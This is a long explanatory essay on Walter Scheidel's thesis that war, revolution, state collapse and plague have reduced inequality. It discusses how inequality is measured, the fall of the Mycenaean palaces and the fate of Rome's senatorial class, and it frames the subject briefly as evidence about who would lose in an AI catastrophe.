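# Historical leveling of elites by state collapse, revolution, mass war and plague, and what it suggests about AI catastrophe

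## The thesis that violent shocks reduce inequality, and how to test it

In most societies since the beginning of farming, a small group at the top has held far more than its share of income, land and office, though the size of that share has varied. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), Walter Scheidel, a historian of ancient Rome at Stanford University, surveyed inequality from the Stone Age to the present and concluded that only violent catastrophes have ever reduced it by much. Historians call a fall in the inequality of income or wealth "leveling". The poor do not necessarily gain from leveling, since it also happens when everyone gets poorer and the rich lose most.

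The thesis bears on a dispute about whom an AI catastrophe would hit, meaning a disaster that AI causes or helps to cause and that kills or ruins very many people but leaves humanity alive. Some expect the wealthy to come through it because they can buy distance and protection. Others expect money and office to be worth little once the markets, courts and governments behind them stop working. No such catastrophe has happened, so past disasters are the nearest thing to evidence, and Scheidel's is the widest survey of what they did to the rich. He told Eaton (2017), in *Is catastrophe the only cure for inequality?*, that people keep asking him whether climate change belongs on his list of levelers, and that he answers that it would probably work through the mechanisms already there. If the same is true of AI, the effect of an AI disaster on inequality would depend largely on which of those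 mechanisms it set off. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, discussed AI as an accelerant on El Podcast, along with collapse as a leveler that has winners as well as losers.

### Four kinds of shock

Scheidel calls his levelers the Four Horsemen: mass-mobilization war, transformative revolution, state collapse and lethal pandemic. *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality* (2017), an extract from his book's introduction, describes the different ways they bring down the rich. In the two world wars, fighting destroyed property, and confiscatory taxes, inflation, state direction of the economy and disrupted world trade reduced the wealth that remained. The wars also helped expand voting rights, unions and the welfare state. Communist revolutionaries seized property and redistributed or collectivized it.

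For most of history, the rich held high office or had connections to those who did, and the state gave their property some protection. When the state collapsed, they lost their offices or connections as well as this protection. Both a very strong state and the collapse of one can therefore ruin the rich. Plague works differently because it kills workers but leaves fields, mills and houses intact. Labor becomes scarce relative to land and capital, so wages rise and rents fall unless landlords and employers keep the old terms in place by force. By Scheidel's account, they often tried to do this and often failed.

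Scheidel claims that every major reduction in inequality on record came from at least one of state collapse, revolution, mass war and plague, and that no peaceful process has reduced it nearly as much. He found that land reform has reduced inequality most where violence or the threat of it backed the reform, and that economic crises reduce it only briefly. In his account, neither democracy nor economic growth narrows the gap by itself, and the extra pay that education brings has depended heavily on violent shocks. His strongest example of peaceful leveling is Latin America in the early 2000s, where income inequality fell by an amount he considers modest and perhaps temporary. In *The Great Leveller*, a post on Oxfam's blog, Duncan Green (2017) raised the Latin American record with him as a reason not to treat his broad historical account as conclusive.

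It is harder to tell whether the decades after 1945 support the thesis, because inequality kept falling in countries at peace, including some that had stayed out of the fighting altogether. Scheidel attributes this to the earlier shocks, arguing that the wars and the fear of communism changed what people in bystander countries expected and what their governments did. He may well be right, but he concedes that the later developments are difficult to disentangle from those shocks. The thesis is also hard to refute if peaceful reforms in one country can be explained by wars in another.

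His own limits on the thesis are substantial. It is "almost universally true that violence has been necessary" for redistribution, he said in Stanford University's *Stanford historian uncovers a grim correlation between violence and inequality*, and "necessary" is the word to hold on to, because he does not think violence is enough. Most wars had no systematic effect. Wars of conquest enriched the winning elite and impoverished the losing one; the Napoleonic wars and the American Civil War had mixed results. Peasant revolts usually failed, and civil wars in developing countries tend to make incomes more unequal. Even the French Revolution leveled far less than the communist revolutions did. Payne (2019), reviewing the book, called this its central paradox: nearly all levelings come from violent shocks, but plenty of violent shocks level nothing. (Like other critics, he looks for the real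 cause elsewhere than in violence.)

Scheidel's evidence shows where large reductions in inequality came from, but predicting whether the next catastrophe would reduce inequality requires studying the shocks that failed to do so as well as those that did.

Archaeologists have found the same mixed pattern much further back. McCoy, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years*, compared house sizes in fortified and unfortified settlements, taking fortification as a sign of war. In Southwest Asia, early fortified settlements were no more unequal than unfortified ones, and sometimes less so, but between about 4300 and 2100 BCE they became more unequal. In southeastern North America, a similar gap opened around 1000 CE, when the large settlement at Cahokia in Illinois was flourishing, and had closed by 1250. McCoy and colleagues link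 the rise in inequality to less collective forms of government, and its persistence in Southwest Asia to farming limited by land rather than labor. These are correlations, and people may build walls because they already have wealth to protect, but the findings are hard to reconcile with any simple rule that war reduces inequality.

Leveling was also temporary. New states replaced fallen ones. Populations grew back after plagues, and the survivors' descendants lost the bargaining power that scarce labor had given the survivors. Since the world wars, top tax rates and union membership have fallen, and inequality has risen again. So each case needs a date for when inequality fell and another for when it rose again.

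### Measuring inequality with and without tax records

The standard measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has everything. It equals the average income gap between all possible pairs of people, divided by twice the average income. In a society of two classes, with equal incomes inside each, the Gini is the upper class's share of income minus its share of the population. *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson, 2011) gives an example of 100 people, of whom 99 live on 10 units each and one has 60. That one person has 5.7 percent of all income and makes up 1 percent of the population, so the Gini is 0.047.

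A top share is an even simpler measure: the percentage of all income or wealth that goes to the richest 1 or 10 percent. History News Network's *Walter Scheidel cites 4 proven ways to reduce inequality* reports that the richest tenth in the United Kingdom once held more than 90 percent of private wealth. Top shares suit the study of elites because they measure the elite's portion directly, but they don't show how the rest is divided among everyone else.

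With either measure, it matters whether the figures are for income or wealth. Ortman, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) explain in *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality* that income is a flow, while wealth is a stock that households build up by saving. Wealth is generally more unequal than income. A shock can hit one before the other. For example, an official who loses his post loses income at once but may live on his estates for years.

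Most tax records good enough for calculating yearly top shares are modern. For earlier centuries, economists use social tables, which list the classes of a society from lords to paupers, with the estimated size and average income of each. Gregory King's famous table for England and Wales in 1688 has 31 classes. Milanovic and colleagues used such tables for 18 of the 28 pre-industrial societies they studied. The tables omit income differences within each class, but in most of their cases allowing for those differences changed the Gini very little. Scheidel, as Payne notes, also uses wages expressed in grain, from those of Egyptian workers in the third century BCE to those of English workers in the late Middle Ages. When a day's pay buys more grain, laborers are presumably gaining on landowners, but wage data don't measure landowners' incomes directly.

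Archaeologists use house sizes to estimate inequality in societies that left no income records. The Global Dynamics of Inequality (GINI) Project, whose data McCoy and colleagues used, has collected data on 53,466 residential units from 1,176 sites, and its members compute a Gini from the floor areas within each settlement. Ortman and colleagues found that in preindustrial settlements, 1 percent more houses goes with about 1.16 percent more total floor area, which is almost exactly the rate at which income should grow with a town's population in theory. They also found that storage takes up a smaller share of large houses than of small ones, which suggests that rich households turned their surplus into coin, valuables and favors owed rather than stored grain. House size therefore tracks income fairly well but understates wealth, especially because a rich family could own several houses and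 archaeologists usually cannot tell an owner from a tenant.

House sizes sometimes fail to reflect differences in wealth. Great Zimbabwe, an Iron Age capital in southern Africa, has left strong evidence of such differences, yet its house sizes give a Gini of only 0.256. *But some were more equal than others*, a study of the Neolithic settlement of Çatalhöyük in Turkey, leaves building size out of its comparison of households. Single sites can also mislead. In *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin*, house Ginis range from 0.016 to 0.620, and the highest come from two small sites that are otherwise unremarkable.

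Grave goods are a less reliable sign of rank, though they look more direct. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* points out that mourners furnish a grave partly for an audience. The goods may therefore reflect the drama around one death more than the family's lasting wealth. If rich burials disappear after a collapse, the elite may have become poor or may only have changed its funerals.

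Skeletons are harder to manipulate for show. *Social stratification reflected in bone mineral density and stature* reports that high-status people in medieval Norway were taller and had denser bones than ordinary parishioners, although the samples from its five burial sites are small and may be unrepresentative. A narrowing height gap would be fair evidence of leveling, but it would appear late because adults keep the height they reached while growing up. Houses also outlast the fortunes that paid for them, so neither height nor housing is much good for dating a sudden leveling.

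The result also depends on which groups are compared. *Toward multiscalar measures of inequality in archaeology* makes this point about settlements, where the figures change between a single site and a region. Payne makes the same point about countries. Scheidel argues that the epidemics Spaniards carried to the Americas reduced inequality within the New World, but Payne objects that colonization was violently widening the gap between the conquered lands and Europe over the same years.

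### Falling shares, losses and replacement

Even a perfect measure of inequality would not show how much the rich lost or whether the same people were at the top afterwards. Inequality, the losses of the rich and turnover at the top can change by very different amounts. Suppose, for example, that the richest ten people in a society of 100 have 60 of its 100 units of income.

If a disaster destroys 40 of those 60 units and leaves the other ninety people with their 40, the top tenth has 20 of the remaining 60, and its share drops to 33 percent. Inequality has fallen steeply although nobody outside the elite has gained anything. If everyone instead loses half, the top tenth has 30 and the rest have 20, so the top share is still 60 percent despite the elite's losses. If the top falls to 30 and the rest to 10, the rich have again lost half, but their share has risen to 75 percent.

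Replacement can happen without any of this. Conquerors or party officials may take the ten best positions and push the former holders into the other ninety, while the economy carries on as before. The top share stays at 60 percent because it measures the income of the top positions, regardless of who holds them. Each member of the old elite sees their income fall from 6 units to 0.44.

| What happens | Top tenth | Everyone else | Top share | Gini* | Loss to the old elite |
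|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.50 | none |
| Only the top loses | 20 | 40 | 33% | 0.23 | 67% |
| Everyone loses half | 30 | 20 | 60% | 0.50 | 50% |
| The rest lose more than the top | 30 | 10 | 75% | 0.65 | 50% |
| New people take the top places | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.50 | 93% |

*Assuming equal incomes within each group.

In this example the old elite does worst in the one case where inequality does not change and the economy does not shrink. Each outcome therefore needs different evidence. Social tables and house sizes can reveal a change in shares. Estates, rents and tax assessments show losses. Replacement shows up only in names, through lists of office-holders, genealogies, and surnames that stay at the top or vanish from it. Finding out whether a family later recovered requires names over several generations.

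The debate over AI and the wealthy is mainly about how much the wealthy would lose, while Scheidel's thesis is mainly about how much they hold relative to everyone else. Evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other. If a catastrophe took half of what the rich own and three quarters of what everyone else owns, the rich would lose heavily but end up with a larger share of the total.

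### The ceiling on inequality in poor societies

In a poor society some rows of that table are impossible, because people who fall far enough die. Milanovic and colleagues turned this into a formula. Write *a* for average income divided by the subsistence minimum, the least a person can live on. Let a tiny elite leave everyone else at bare subsistence and take all the rest. The Gini then reaches its highest feasible value:

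G* = (*a* − 1)/*a*

If average income is *a* times subsistence and everyone outside a tiny elite lives at subsistence, they receive about 1/*a* of total income and the elite receives the remaining 1 − 1/*a*. The Gini is then the elite's share of income minus its share of the population. Since the population share is close to zero, the maximum Gini is also about 1 − 1/*a*. (If the elite is a fraction *e* of the population, the maximum is (1 − *e*)(1 − 1/*a*).) The maximum is 0.5 when average income is twice subsistence, 0.2 when it is 1.25 times subsistence, and zero when it equals subsistence, because there is no surplus for an elite to take.

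In the earlier example, 100 people have 100 units, so average income is 1. If subsistence is 0.4 units a head, *a* is 2.5, and the ninety, with 0.44 each, are a little above the line. If a collapse then halves total income to 50 units, *a* falls to 1.25. An evenly spread loss would leave the ninety with 0.22 each, and they would starve. Keeping them alive takes 36 units and leaves 14 for the top ten, whose share falls from 60 percent to at most 28, while the Gini falls from 0.5 to 0.18. Impoverishment alone reduces inequality here, without anyone taxing the rich or seizing their land.

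Inequality in real agrarian societies was often close enough to the feasible maximum for this to matter. In the 28 societies that Milanovic and colleagues examined, from the Roman Empire in 14 CE to British India in 1947, it averaged 77 percent of that maximum. For the Roman Empire, they put average income at 2.1 times subsistence, the maximum feasible Gini at 0.53 and the actual Gini at 0.39. By their formula, a fall in average income of a little over a fifth would have lowered the maximum Gini to the actual one, and any further fall would have forced inequality down.

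These figures are less precise than they look, because they depend on setting subsistence at $300 a year in 1990 prices. With the $400 that the economic historian Angus Maddison preferred, Rome's ceiling would be about 0.37, slightly below its estimated Gini. Inequality can also exceed the limit for a while, because people can live below subsistence by borrowing, selling what they own and going hungry. That or measurement error may explain why estimated inequality was 113 percent of the maximum in Mughal India in 1750 and 106 percent in New Spain around 1790.

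Also, the ceiling applies to income but not to wealth. People with no property can live on wages, so poverty doesn't cap the share of land or treasure that a few families can own.

RANE's *The Price We Pay for Better Living* (2017), a review of Scheidel's book, infers from history that societies normally become as unequal as they can and stay that way. This describes many agrarian societies fairly well but rich modern ones badly. Milanovic and colleagues estimate that around 2000 a typical country had reached slightly less than 40 percent of its maximum feasible inequality. A society that far below its maximum can become poorer and more unequal at the same time, as Russia did in the early years after communism. In the United States in 2000, average income was roughly 78 times subsistence and the Gini was 0.40. Average income would have to fall by about 98 percent before the maximum feasible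 Gini dropped to 0.40.

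## The fall of the Bronze Age palaces, about 1200 BC

In the thirteenth century BC, kings ruled much of southern and central Greece from palaces at Mycenae, Tiryns, Pylos, Thebes and a few other sites. Historians call these kings and their subjects Mycenaeans. By about 1180 BC the palaces had fallen. Their ruling class lost its offices, income and buildings, and no comparable class took its place for centuries. It is much harder to establish what happened to everyone else.

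The kingdoms were small. The urban core of a major Greek settlement would have fit inside a single monumental complex in the Near East, according to *Collections* (2026), a survey of the period on the history blog ACOUP. *Demographic and Domestic Economic Change in Early Greece* (Murray 2017) cites an estimate of 6,400 people for Mycenae, though at least one specialist thinks this is too high. At the same population density, Pylos would have had about 3,000 people.

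### How the palaces supported a ruling class

A king, called the *wanax*, headed each kingdom. His scribes kept accounts on unbaked clay tablets in Linear B, a script for an early form of Greek. The tablets survive because the fires that destroyed the palaces hardened them, so most cover only the last months of an archive. Those from Pylos, in southwestern Greece, list sixteen districts that owed the palace set amounts of goods such as cloth and hides. They also record bronze that officials weighed out to smiths, and rations of grain and figs for several hundred women, many of them textile workers, and their children. On one tablet, the king's estate is recorded as three times the size of the next-ranking official's.

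Lemos explains in *Early Iron Age Economies* that the palaces monopolized luxuries such as fine textiles and perfumes, and exchanged them for copper, tin and the goods that the elite displayed at funerals. But the palaces did not run the whole economy. Potters worked without strict palace control, and farmers raised crops that never appear in the tablets.

Suppose a village owes the king twelve hides a year. The palace records the debt on a tablet that perhaps a few dozen people in the kingdom can read. An official uses the record to collect the hides, or to note a shortfall and press for the rest. The palace also gives materials to workers who live on its rations. It trades some of what they make for metal from abroad and gives some away to keep the loyalty of regional nobles and of the armed men who are much of the reason the village pays.

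When a palace burned, its collectors no longer knew who owed what. The stores were gone, so the weavers and smiths left to find food, and there was no fine cloth to exchange for metal. The king also had nothing to give his armed men, so he could not use force to collect from the villages without records. Builders had repaired damaged palaces before, so a fire alone was not necessarily fatal, but a king who had also lost his staff and followers had to restore everything at once. The villagers only had to keep farming, and they still had their seed, animals and olive trees, most of which the palace had never managed.

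ACOUP finds signs of trouble around 1250 BC, when some sites burned and people strengthened the walls of others. It dates the destruction or collapse of nearly all the palace centers to between about 1200 and 1180. Nobody knows who set the fires. Egyptian inscriptions describe attacks by groups whom modern historians call the Sea Peoples, but Fischer and Bürge (2017) use "Sea Peoples phenomenon" to mean both the attackers and the effects of the whole turbulent period. Rebels, rival kings or earthquakes could have brought down individual palaces, so we can't safely assume that the fall of the Mycenaean kings was a popular revolution.

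Lemos thinks it significant that no one tried to restore palace administration after 1200. Linear B disappeared with it, and Greeks did not write again until they adopted an alphabet about four centuries later. The palace ruler's title, *wanax*, survived mainly in poetry and as a title for gods. The later Greek word for king, *basileus*, comes from the tablets' word for a local headman, who might oversee a group of bronze smiths. Such a headman depended on the palace for metal, but his standing in his own village probably survived its fall.

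The regions where people fared best after 1200 BC fit this account fairly well. Lemos reports that recovery was especially quick where palace control had been weak. Messenia, the territory of Pylos, lost most of its archaeologically visible population, while burials in northwestern Greece suggest that the population there grew. Sites along the Euboean Gulf thrived, though several had suffered destruction early in the twelfth century. Tiryns fits less well, because it had been a palace center, yet newcomers arrived and the town expanded after the palace fell.

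### Ugarit, the Hittites and Egypt

The Greek kings belonged to a network of courts around the eastern Mediterranean that depended on one another's goods. The archaeologist Eric Cline stresses in Big Think's *The late Bronze Age was the last time our world was this connected* that none of the great powers was self-sufficient. Several of them failed within a few decades, but their rulers' fates varied.

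Ugarit, a rich port on the Syrian coast, suffered most. Its last king, Ammurapi, wrote to the ruler of Cyprus that enemy ships had burned his towns while his troops were in Hittite country and his fleet was off southern Anatolia. Attackers destroyed the city around 1185 BC, and nobody rebuilt it. Some residents had hidden valuables there and never returned for them. Many residents may have escaped, but the dynasty ended and the merchants lost the port that had made them rich.

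The Hittite kings, who ruled most of Anatolia and northern Syria, lost their capital, Hattusa, at about the same time. Excavators found few valuables in its burned public buildings, which suggests that the court had packed and left before the fire. The main royal line then disappears from the record, but a junior branch kept ruling at Carchemish, on the Euphrates, where a Hittite king had installed his son more than a century earlier. One of that son's descendants, Kuzi-Teshub, took the imperial title of Great King over a much smaller territory, so the family arguably rose in rank when the empire fell.

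Egypt kept its monarchy, and its elite changed in composition much more than it fell. Ramesses III repelled invaders around 1177 BC, but about twenty years later the craftsmen who built the royal tombs stopped work because their grain rations were late, and conspirators at his own court killed him. Within a few decades Egypt had lost its possessions in Canaan. After about 1070, kings in the Nile delta shared the country with the high priests of Amun at Thebes. Scribes kept accounts throughout, and the temples had their own land and storehouses, so when royal power shrank, an organized group was ready to take over part of it.

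Cline's *After 1177 B.C.* (2024), a study of the centuries that followed, ranks the Phoenicians and Cypriots as the societies that adapted best, while Egypt merely coped and the Hittite empire failed. The upheaval ruined Ugarit's merchants, but traders from Cyprus and from Phoenicia, a little farther down the coast, expanded into the markets it opened.

### Houses and graves after the palaces

The Greek elite lived in much smaller buildings after the palaces fell. The main building at Pylos had covered well over 1,000 square meters. Among the post-palace buildings that Lemos lists, a complex at Vronda in Crete covered about 198 square meters and Building B at Mitrou in central Greece about 111. Building B was no smaller than its Mycenaean predecessors, so a prosperous household at Mitrou had as much space in the twelfth century as before. At Nichoria, near Pylos, residents abandoned their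 houses after the palace fell. When the site revived, one large household dominated it, in a building that grew from 73.5 to 127 square meters.

These measurements suggest that the gap between the largest residence and an ordinary one narrowed, but not that it closed. The complex at Vronda had ample storage, probably controlled by local leaders who could use the surplus for feasts. In the tenth century, people at Lefkandi on the island of Euboea built a funerary building of nearly 500 square meters. The burials beneath its floor contained a man's ashes wrapped in an exceptional garment, a woman with gold ornaments, and several horses. In Athens, mourners placed model granaries in the grave of a wealthy woman. By then some Greeks were again rich enough to bury a great deal of wealth, although they had no palaces or scribes.

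A Gini coefficient calculated from these buildings would be unreliable, because they are a selection of excavated houses and the larger ones attract attention. Excavators have also found few houses from the eleventh and tenth centuries, so for much of the period the evidence comes from graves. Later average house sizes are misleading too. Houses at Eretria and Oropos in the eighth century averaged only about 60 square meters, but several buildings often stood inside one walled compound, and a family group probably used them together.

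### Whether ordinary people gained

In *The rewards of ruin*, Luke Kemp makes the fullest case that ordinary people benefited. He argues that the end of the Bronze Age states was not an apocalypse, "nor even an entirely bad thing for citizens". Farmers no longer had to hand over grain to tax collectors and could grow a wider range of food, and people who left the towns caught fewer infections. He also cites the archaeologist Guy Middleton's remark that when the earlier empires of Akkad and Ur fell in Mesopotamia, an average person might not have noticed. The same is hard to believe of Messenia, though it may be true of a farmer in a region with no palace.

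The gains would also have depended on how much the palace had taken. For a family near subsistence, even a small levy can mean a missed meal, so abolishing it matters. But the palaces had left some farming alone, which can explain both why villages survived and why some of them had little to gain when the palaces fell.

Kemp's most memorable evidence is height. Mycenaean kings averaged 172.5 cm, he reports, against 166.1 cm for their peasant counterparts. A gap of more than 6 cm would suggest that the royal children ate much better. The numbers go back to J. Lawrence Angel, an American anthropologist who published a long series of heights from Greek skeletons in 1984. Boix and Rosenbluth (2013), in *Bones of Contention*, cite his work in a study of height inequality and political power, along with a 1912 catalogue of Egypt's royal mummies. (Kemp reports a similar gap in Egypt, from 31 royal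 mummies.)

Angel's tall skeletons come from royal graves at Mycenae of about 1500 BC, three centuries before the palaces fell. His 166.1 cm is an average for ordinary people who lived even earlier, in the Middle Bronze Age. The comparison is decent evidence that an early warrior dynasty ate better than most people, although a few related men may also have inherited their height. It cannot show how large the gap was in 1200 BC or whether it closed afterwards. The royal sample is also old and incomplete. Musgrave and Prag recently made the first study of the skeletons from one of the two royal grave circles since Angel examined them in 1937, and could not find human remains from two of its six graves.

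There is also no easy way to assemble a better sample. Schepartz, Miller-Antonio and Murphy (2009) point out in *Differential health among the Mycenaeans of Messenia* that archaeologists long took a grand tomb as a sign of high rank. If that assumption is wrong for some tombs, researchers who rely on it will put some skeletons in the wrong class before measuring them.

Kemp says that after the collapse, men's heights began to rise across the eastern Mediterranean and women's rose faster than before. Angel's Greek height series gives this little support in the short run. Men averaged 166.8 cm in the Late Bronze Age and 166.7 cm in the Early Iron Age, and reached about 170 cm only in the classical period. Women gained roughly half a centimeter across the collapse. *Economic Growth in Ancient Greece* (Pseudoerasmus, 2015) reports that the historian Ian Morris found too few skeletons to draw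 strong conclusions about Greek stature.

Burial customs make the shortage worse, because many Greeks of the Early Iron Age cremated their dead, and nobody can calculate height from cremated bone. For the Early Iron Age cemeteries in the Athenian agora, Lemos gives a mean height based on only eight adults. They were of typical height for the period but shorter than the people buried at Torone in the north. Some Athenian skeletons that Angel classed as adults in the 1970s turned out to be children. There are a few encouraging signs, such as the generally good health of the people buried in the twelfth-century cemetery at Achaia Clauss, but that region had no major palace.

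Better-attested improvements came much later, between 800 and 300 BC, when Greek houses grew markedly and people died at older ages. In *Humanity's Endgame*, a profile of Kemp, Wismayer describes the end of the Mycenaeans as leading to a cultural flowering and the beginnings of Athenian democracy. Perhaps the palaces had to fall before city-states could develop, but the gap was at least four centuries, so people who lost their homes in the collapse did not benefit.

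### How many died and how many left

Other scholars put more weight on the shrinking population. Murray thinks Greece probably lost 40 to 60 percent of its people between the late thirteenth and late eleventh centuries. She tentatively estimates that the core areas had about 600,000 people in the Bronze Age and 330,000 at the lowest point, a fall of 45 percent. Spread evenly over two centuries, that is about 0.3 percent a year. A modest excess of deaths over births, or steady emigration, could produce such a decline without a massacre.

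Earlier scholars proposed much steeper losses. Anthony Snodgrass put the fall at 75 percent, and Vincent Desborough at 90 percent by the end of the twelfth century. Both based their estimates on the number of known sites. Morris later showed that such rapid declines would have required catastrophic mortality.

Every indicator of population also changes for other reasons. Murray counts about 450 excavated cemeteries from the last palace period and 205 from the period after it. But most Bronze Age tombs held several people, while most Iron Age graves held one, so cemetery counts can't be converted directly into population. Surveyors in the southern Argolid, near Mycenae, found 27 definite sites from the later Mycenaean era and one from around the tenth century BC. The area may have emptied, or people may have lived in small, shifting settlements and left little recognizable pottery. Lemos accepts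 that the population fell but distrusts estimates that work backwards from classical Greece.

Kemp considers the loss figures for ancient collapses "likely exaggerated", largely because archaeologists have trouble telling whether people died or left. He notes that in Syria's recent civil war, about twenty people fled their homes for each one killed. The comparison is reasonable, but people who flee can lose their land, animals and relatives. In Crete, communities moved from the coast to defensible sites in the mountains, which suggests that life had become harder.

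Depopulation also makes any improvement in living standards harder to interpret. If Murray's totals are right and farmland did not shrink, each survivor had about 80 percent more of it. Better diets would then be expected, and would owe as much to the smaller population as to the loss of the palaces. Murray finds the same problem in the evidence for trade. Imports fell sharply after 1200 BC, and she argues that having fewer people to buy foreign goods explains this better than the breakdown of sea routes that many scholars infer.

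The loss of skills affected the elite more than ordinary people. Craftsmen stopped painting palace walls and building huge vaulted tombs, and scribes stopped writing, but farmers had probably never commissioned frescoes or read tablets. Women still wove cloth in every house, and potters and metalworkers kept working. But the palace craftsmen and scribes lost their livelihoods. The textile workers who had lived on palace rations may have gone hungry or gained their freedom, though no surviving source records which.

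### The evidence on violence

If the palaces had limited violence, injuries should be more common in skeletons from after their fall. In *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak (2023) looked for head injuries and weapon wounds in 3,539 skeletons and found them in 323, or 9.1 percent. To exclude most accidents, they counted skull injuries only above the line where a hat brim would sit. Violence peaked between about 4500 and 3300 BC, as the first cities formed, and declined as states became stronger. Baten and colleagues describe it as rising again between the Late Bronze Age and the Iron Age.

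Kemp treats this later rise as a second wave of violence and blames the small armed groups that fought to build new states. Baten and colleagues say the earlier decline fits the idea that mature states, with courts and law codes, restrained killing. Both readings may be partly right, but the sample is a poor guide to the events of 1200 BC. Only 65 of the 3,539 skeletons date from the Late Bronze Age, 51 of them from Mesopotamia, and none of the full sample comes from Greece or Egypt. The Iron Age group spans eight centuries and includes victims of the Assyrian empire's wars, long after the palaces had gone. Across the whole region, the difference between the two periods was not statistically significant (p = 0.482). If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost half the time. Baten and colleagues advise caution about the Late Bronze Age result.

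Archaeologists also cannot count the dead elite from skeletons. An arrow wound in the stomach may leave no mark on bone, a king who died in exile would not be buried in a royal cemetery, and the skeleton of a nobleman who became a farmer looks like any other farmer's. The Pylos tablets name hundreds of people, from landholders to shepherds, but nobody in Greece wrote down a name for some four hundred years after the palace burned. At Carchemish, historians can use inscriptions and seals to trace a royal family across the collapse. In Greece, the chiefs of the Iron Age could have been grandsons of palace nobles, of village headmen or of the men who burned the palaces.

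## The Roman senatorial class after the western empire

In AD 400 the senators of Rome were probably the richest private landowners in the Mediterranean world, with estates in many provinces, although emperors and generals had long since taken control of the government from them. Over the next two centuries the western half of the empire broke up into kingdoms, and the senatorial class disappeared. Historians can follow some senators through the collapse, as they cannot with the nobles of the Greek palaces, because senators wrote letters, held datable offices and handed down family names. In this section, "the elite" means the senators and the provincial nobles who shared their education and offices.

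### How rich the senators were

The best figures for senatorial incomes come from Olympiodorus, whom *Olympiodorus of Thebes and the History of the West (A.D. 407–425)* (2012) presents as the first of the Byzantine diplomats. In a fragment of his history that the classicist Alan Cameron examined in *Probus' Praetorian Games* (1984), Olympiodorus says that many great houses at Rome drew 4,000 pounds of gold a year from their estates, plus grain, wine and other produce worth a third as much. Houses of the second rank drew 1,000 to 1,500 pounds. Four thousand Roman pounds is about 1.3 tonnes of gold, enough for 288,000 solidi, the standard gold coin.

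Senators spent on the same scale. When a young man became praetor, his family had to put on public games, and Olympiodorus gives the cost to three families as 1,200, 2,000 and 4,000 pounds of gold. Cameron argues that the family that spent 1,200 pounds was nowhere near the front rank, although the young man's uncle was a consul. All these numbers are suspiciously round, and they survive only because a scholar in ninth-century Constantinople copied extracts from Olympiodorus.

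Historians have little evidence for how income was distributed across the Roman empire as a whole. In *The Size of the Economy and the Distribution of Income*, Scheidel and Friesen (2009) estimate the distribution for about AD 150, when the empire had perhaps 70 million people, using a method they call "controlled conjecture". Any guess about elite income limits the other guesses, because the incomes of the rich, the state and everyone else must add up to one total.

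For the elite, they assumed that each time wealth doubles, the number of households drops by two thirds, so each step up holds two thirds as much total wealth as the step below. The bottom step is 125,000 sesterces, a fairly modest fortune for a town councillor. With about 216,000 elite households, the steps add up to 53 billion sesterces, which at a 6 percent return yields 3.2 billion a year. The assumption also gives a believable largest fortune, about 250 million sesterces. If the number of households halved at each step, the richest man would own 16 billion, not far short of a year's income for the entire empire. If it fell by three quarters, he would own 64 million, and ancient writers mention much larger fortunes.

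On these assumptions, the richest 1 percent of households received 16 to 19 percent of all income. The Gini coefficient was 0.42 to 0.44, perhaps 80 percent of the feasible maximum. Big Think reports a similar, newer estimate, with a Gini of 0.46 and 19 percent of income going to the top 1 percent.

Wealth at the very top may have been more concentrated by the time of Olympiodorus than in the second century. At second-century coin weights, the largest fortune in Scheidel and Friesen's model would have brought in about 3,300 pounds of gold a year, less than the income Olympiodorus reports for "many" houses. This comparison is only suggestive, because gold did not buy the same amount in both periods. The surviving land registers, nearly all from Egypt, are too mixed to settle the question. Scheidel and Friesen cite Ginis of 0.43 for villagers at Karanis in 308 and 0.82 for landowners around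 Hermopolis a few decades later.

### What the fortunes depended on

Melania the Younger, an heiress, sold her property in the early fifth century to live as an ascetic. According to her biographer, she had owned estates in Italy, Sicily, Spain, Africa and Britain. Before a senator in Rome could spend the rent from an African farm, an agent had to collect it and a ship had to carry the gold or grain across the sea. According to a passage that Heller reproduces, easy and fairly cheap sea transport "tied the provinces together". If a neighbor claimed the farm, a judge in Carthage had to uphold the senator's title, and people had to obey the ruling. Soldiers also had to keep raiders away from the tenants.

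Taxes paid for soldiers and judges. Ancient governments could not borrow large sums in an emergency, so the army "relied on immediate access to taxable wealth", in the words of a history of Rome's fall quoted on Chicago Boyz. Each province the emperors lost therefore reduced the pay of the troops who had to defend the next one. Senators made this worse because they were well placed to delay or escape their taxes. In a chapter comparing the ends of the Roman and Han Chinese empires, Scheidel argues that the growing wealth and power of elites slowly weakened both states from within.

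"The rich are beneficiaries of the state," he told Stanford University. Few rich people have depended on a state as much as Roman senators did, so they are an obvious model for today's AI investors. But some landowners needed the state less than others. A noble whose farms all lay around one town could arm his tenants and negotiate with whichever king arrived, but nobody could do that in five provinces at once. If this reasoning is right, the largest and most scattered fortunes should have fallen first, and regional families should have had a better chance of keeping theirs.

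### Britain and Africa

The western provinces fell in different ways and at different times. Sarris (2014) writes in *Urban and Rural Economies in the Age of Attila* that the economic and social upheaval in the north and west began in the fifth century and culminated in the sixth and seventh.

Change was fastest in Britain, where Roman government ended around 410. The supply of new coins, which had mostly arrived as army pay, had dried up a few years earlier. The owners of villas, the large country houses at the center of Roman estates, had sold their surplus to soldiers and townspeople and spent the proceeds on mosaics and heated rooms. Some held on for a while, and at Chedworth in Gloucestershire somebody laid a new mosaic floor after 424. But the villa economy had gone within about a century of the Roman withdrawal.

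According to SuperSummary's study guide to Scheidel's book, house sizes in Britain became much more unequal under Roman rule and much less so afterwards. Archaeologists miss timber buildings more easily than stone ones, so the fall in inequality may look steeper than it was. Even so, Britain has the best evidence of leveling in the West, since nobody there seems to have lived in anything like a large villa by the late fifth century. The villa owners clearly lost their income too, but it is less certain who replaced them. In the west, British kings held hillforts and imported wine from the Mediterranean. Settlers from across the North Sea took over the east, where lavish burials such as Sutton Hoo appear only around 600. The written record is too thin for historians to trace a villa-owning family into either group.

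In Africa the estates stayed productive but changed hands. The Vandals, a Germanic people who had crossed from Spain in 429, captured Carthage in 439. Their king, Geiseric, took the best land in the surrounding province for his family and his warriors and drove out many of the owners. Absentee landlords in Rome also lost their rents from that province. In 451 the western emperor Valentinian III granted some of the exiles leases on public land farther west, which they probably needed because they had no estates elsewhere.

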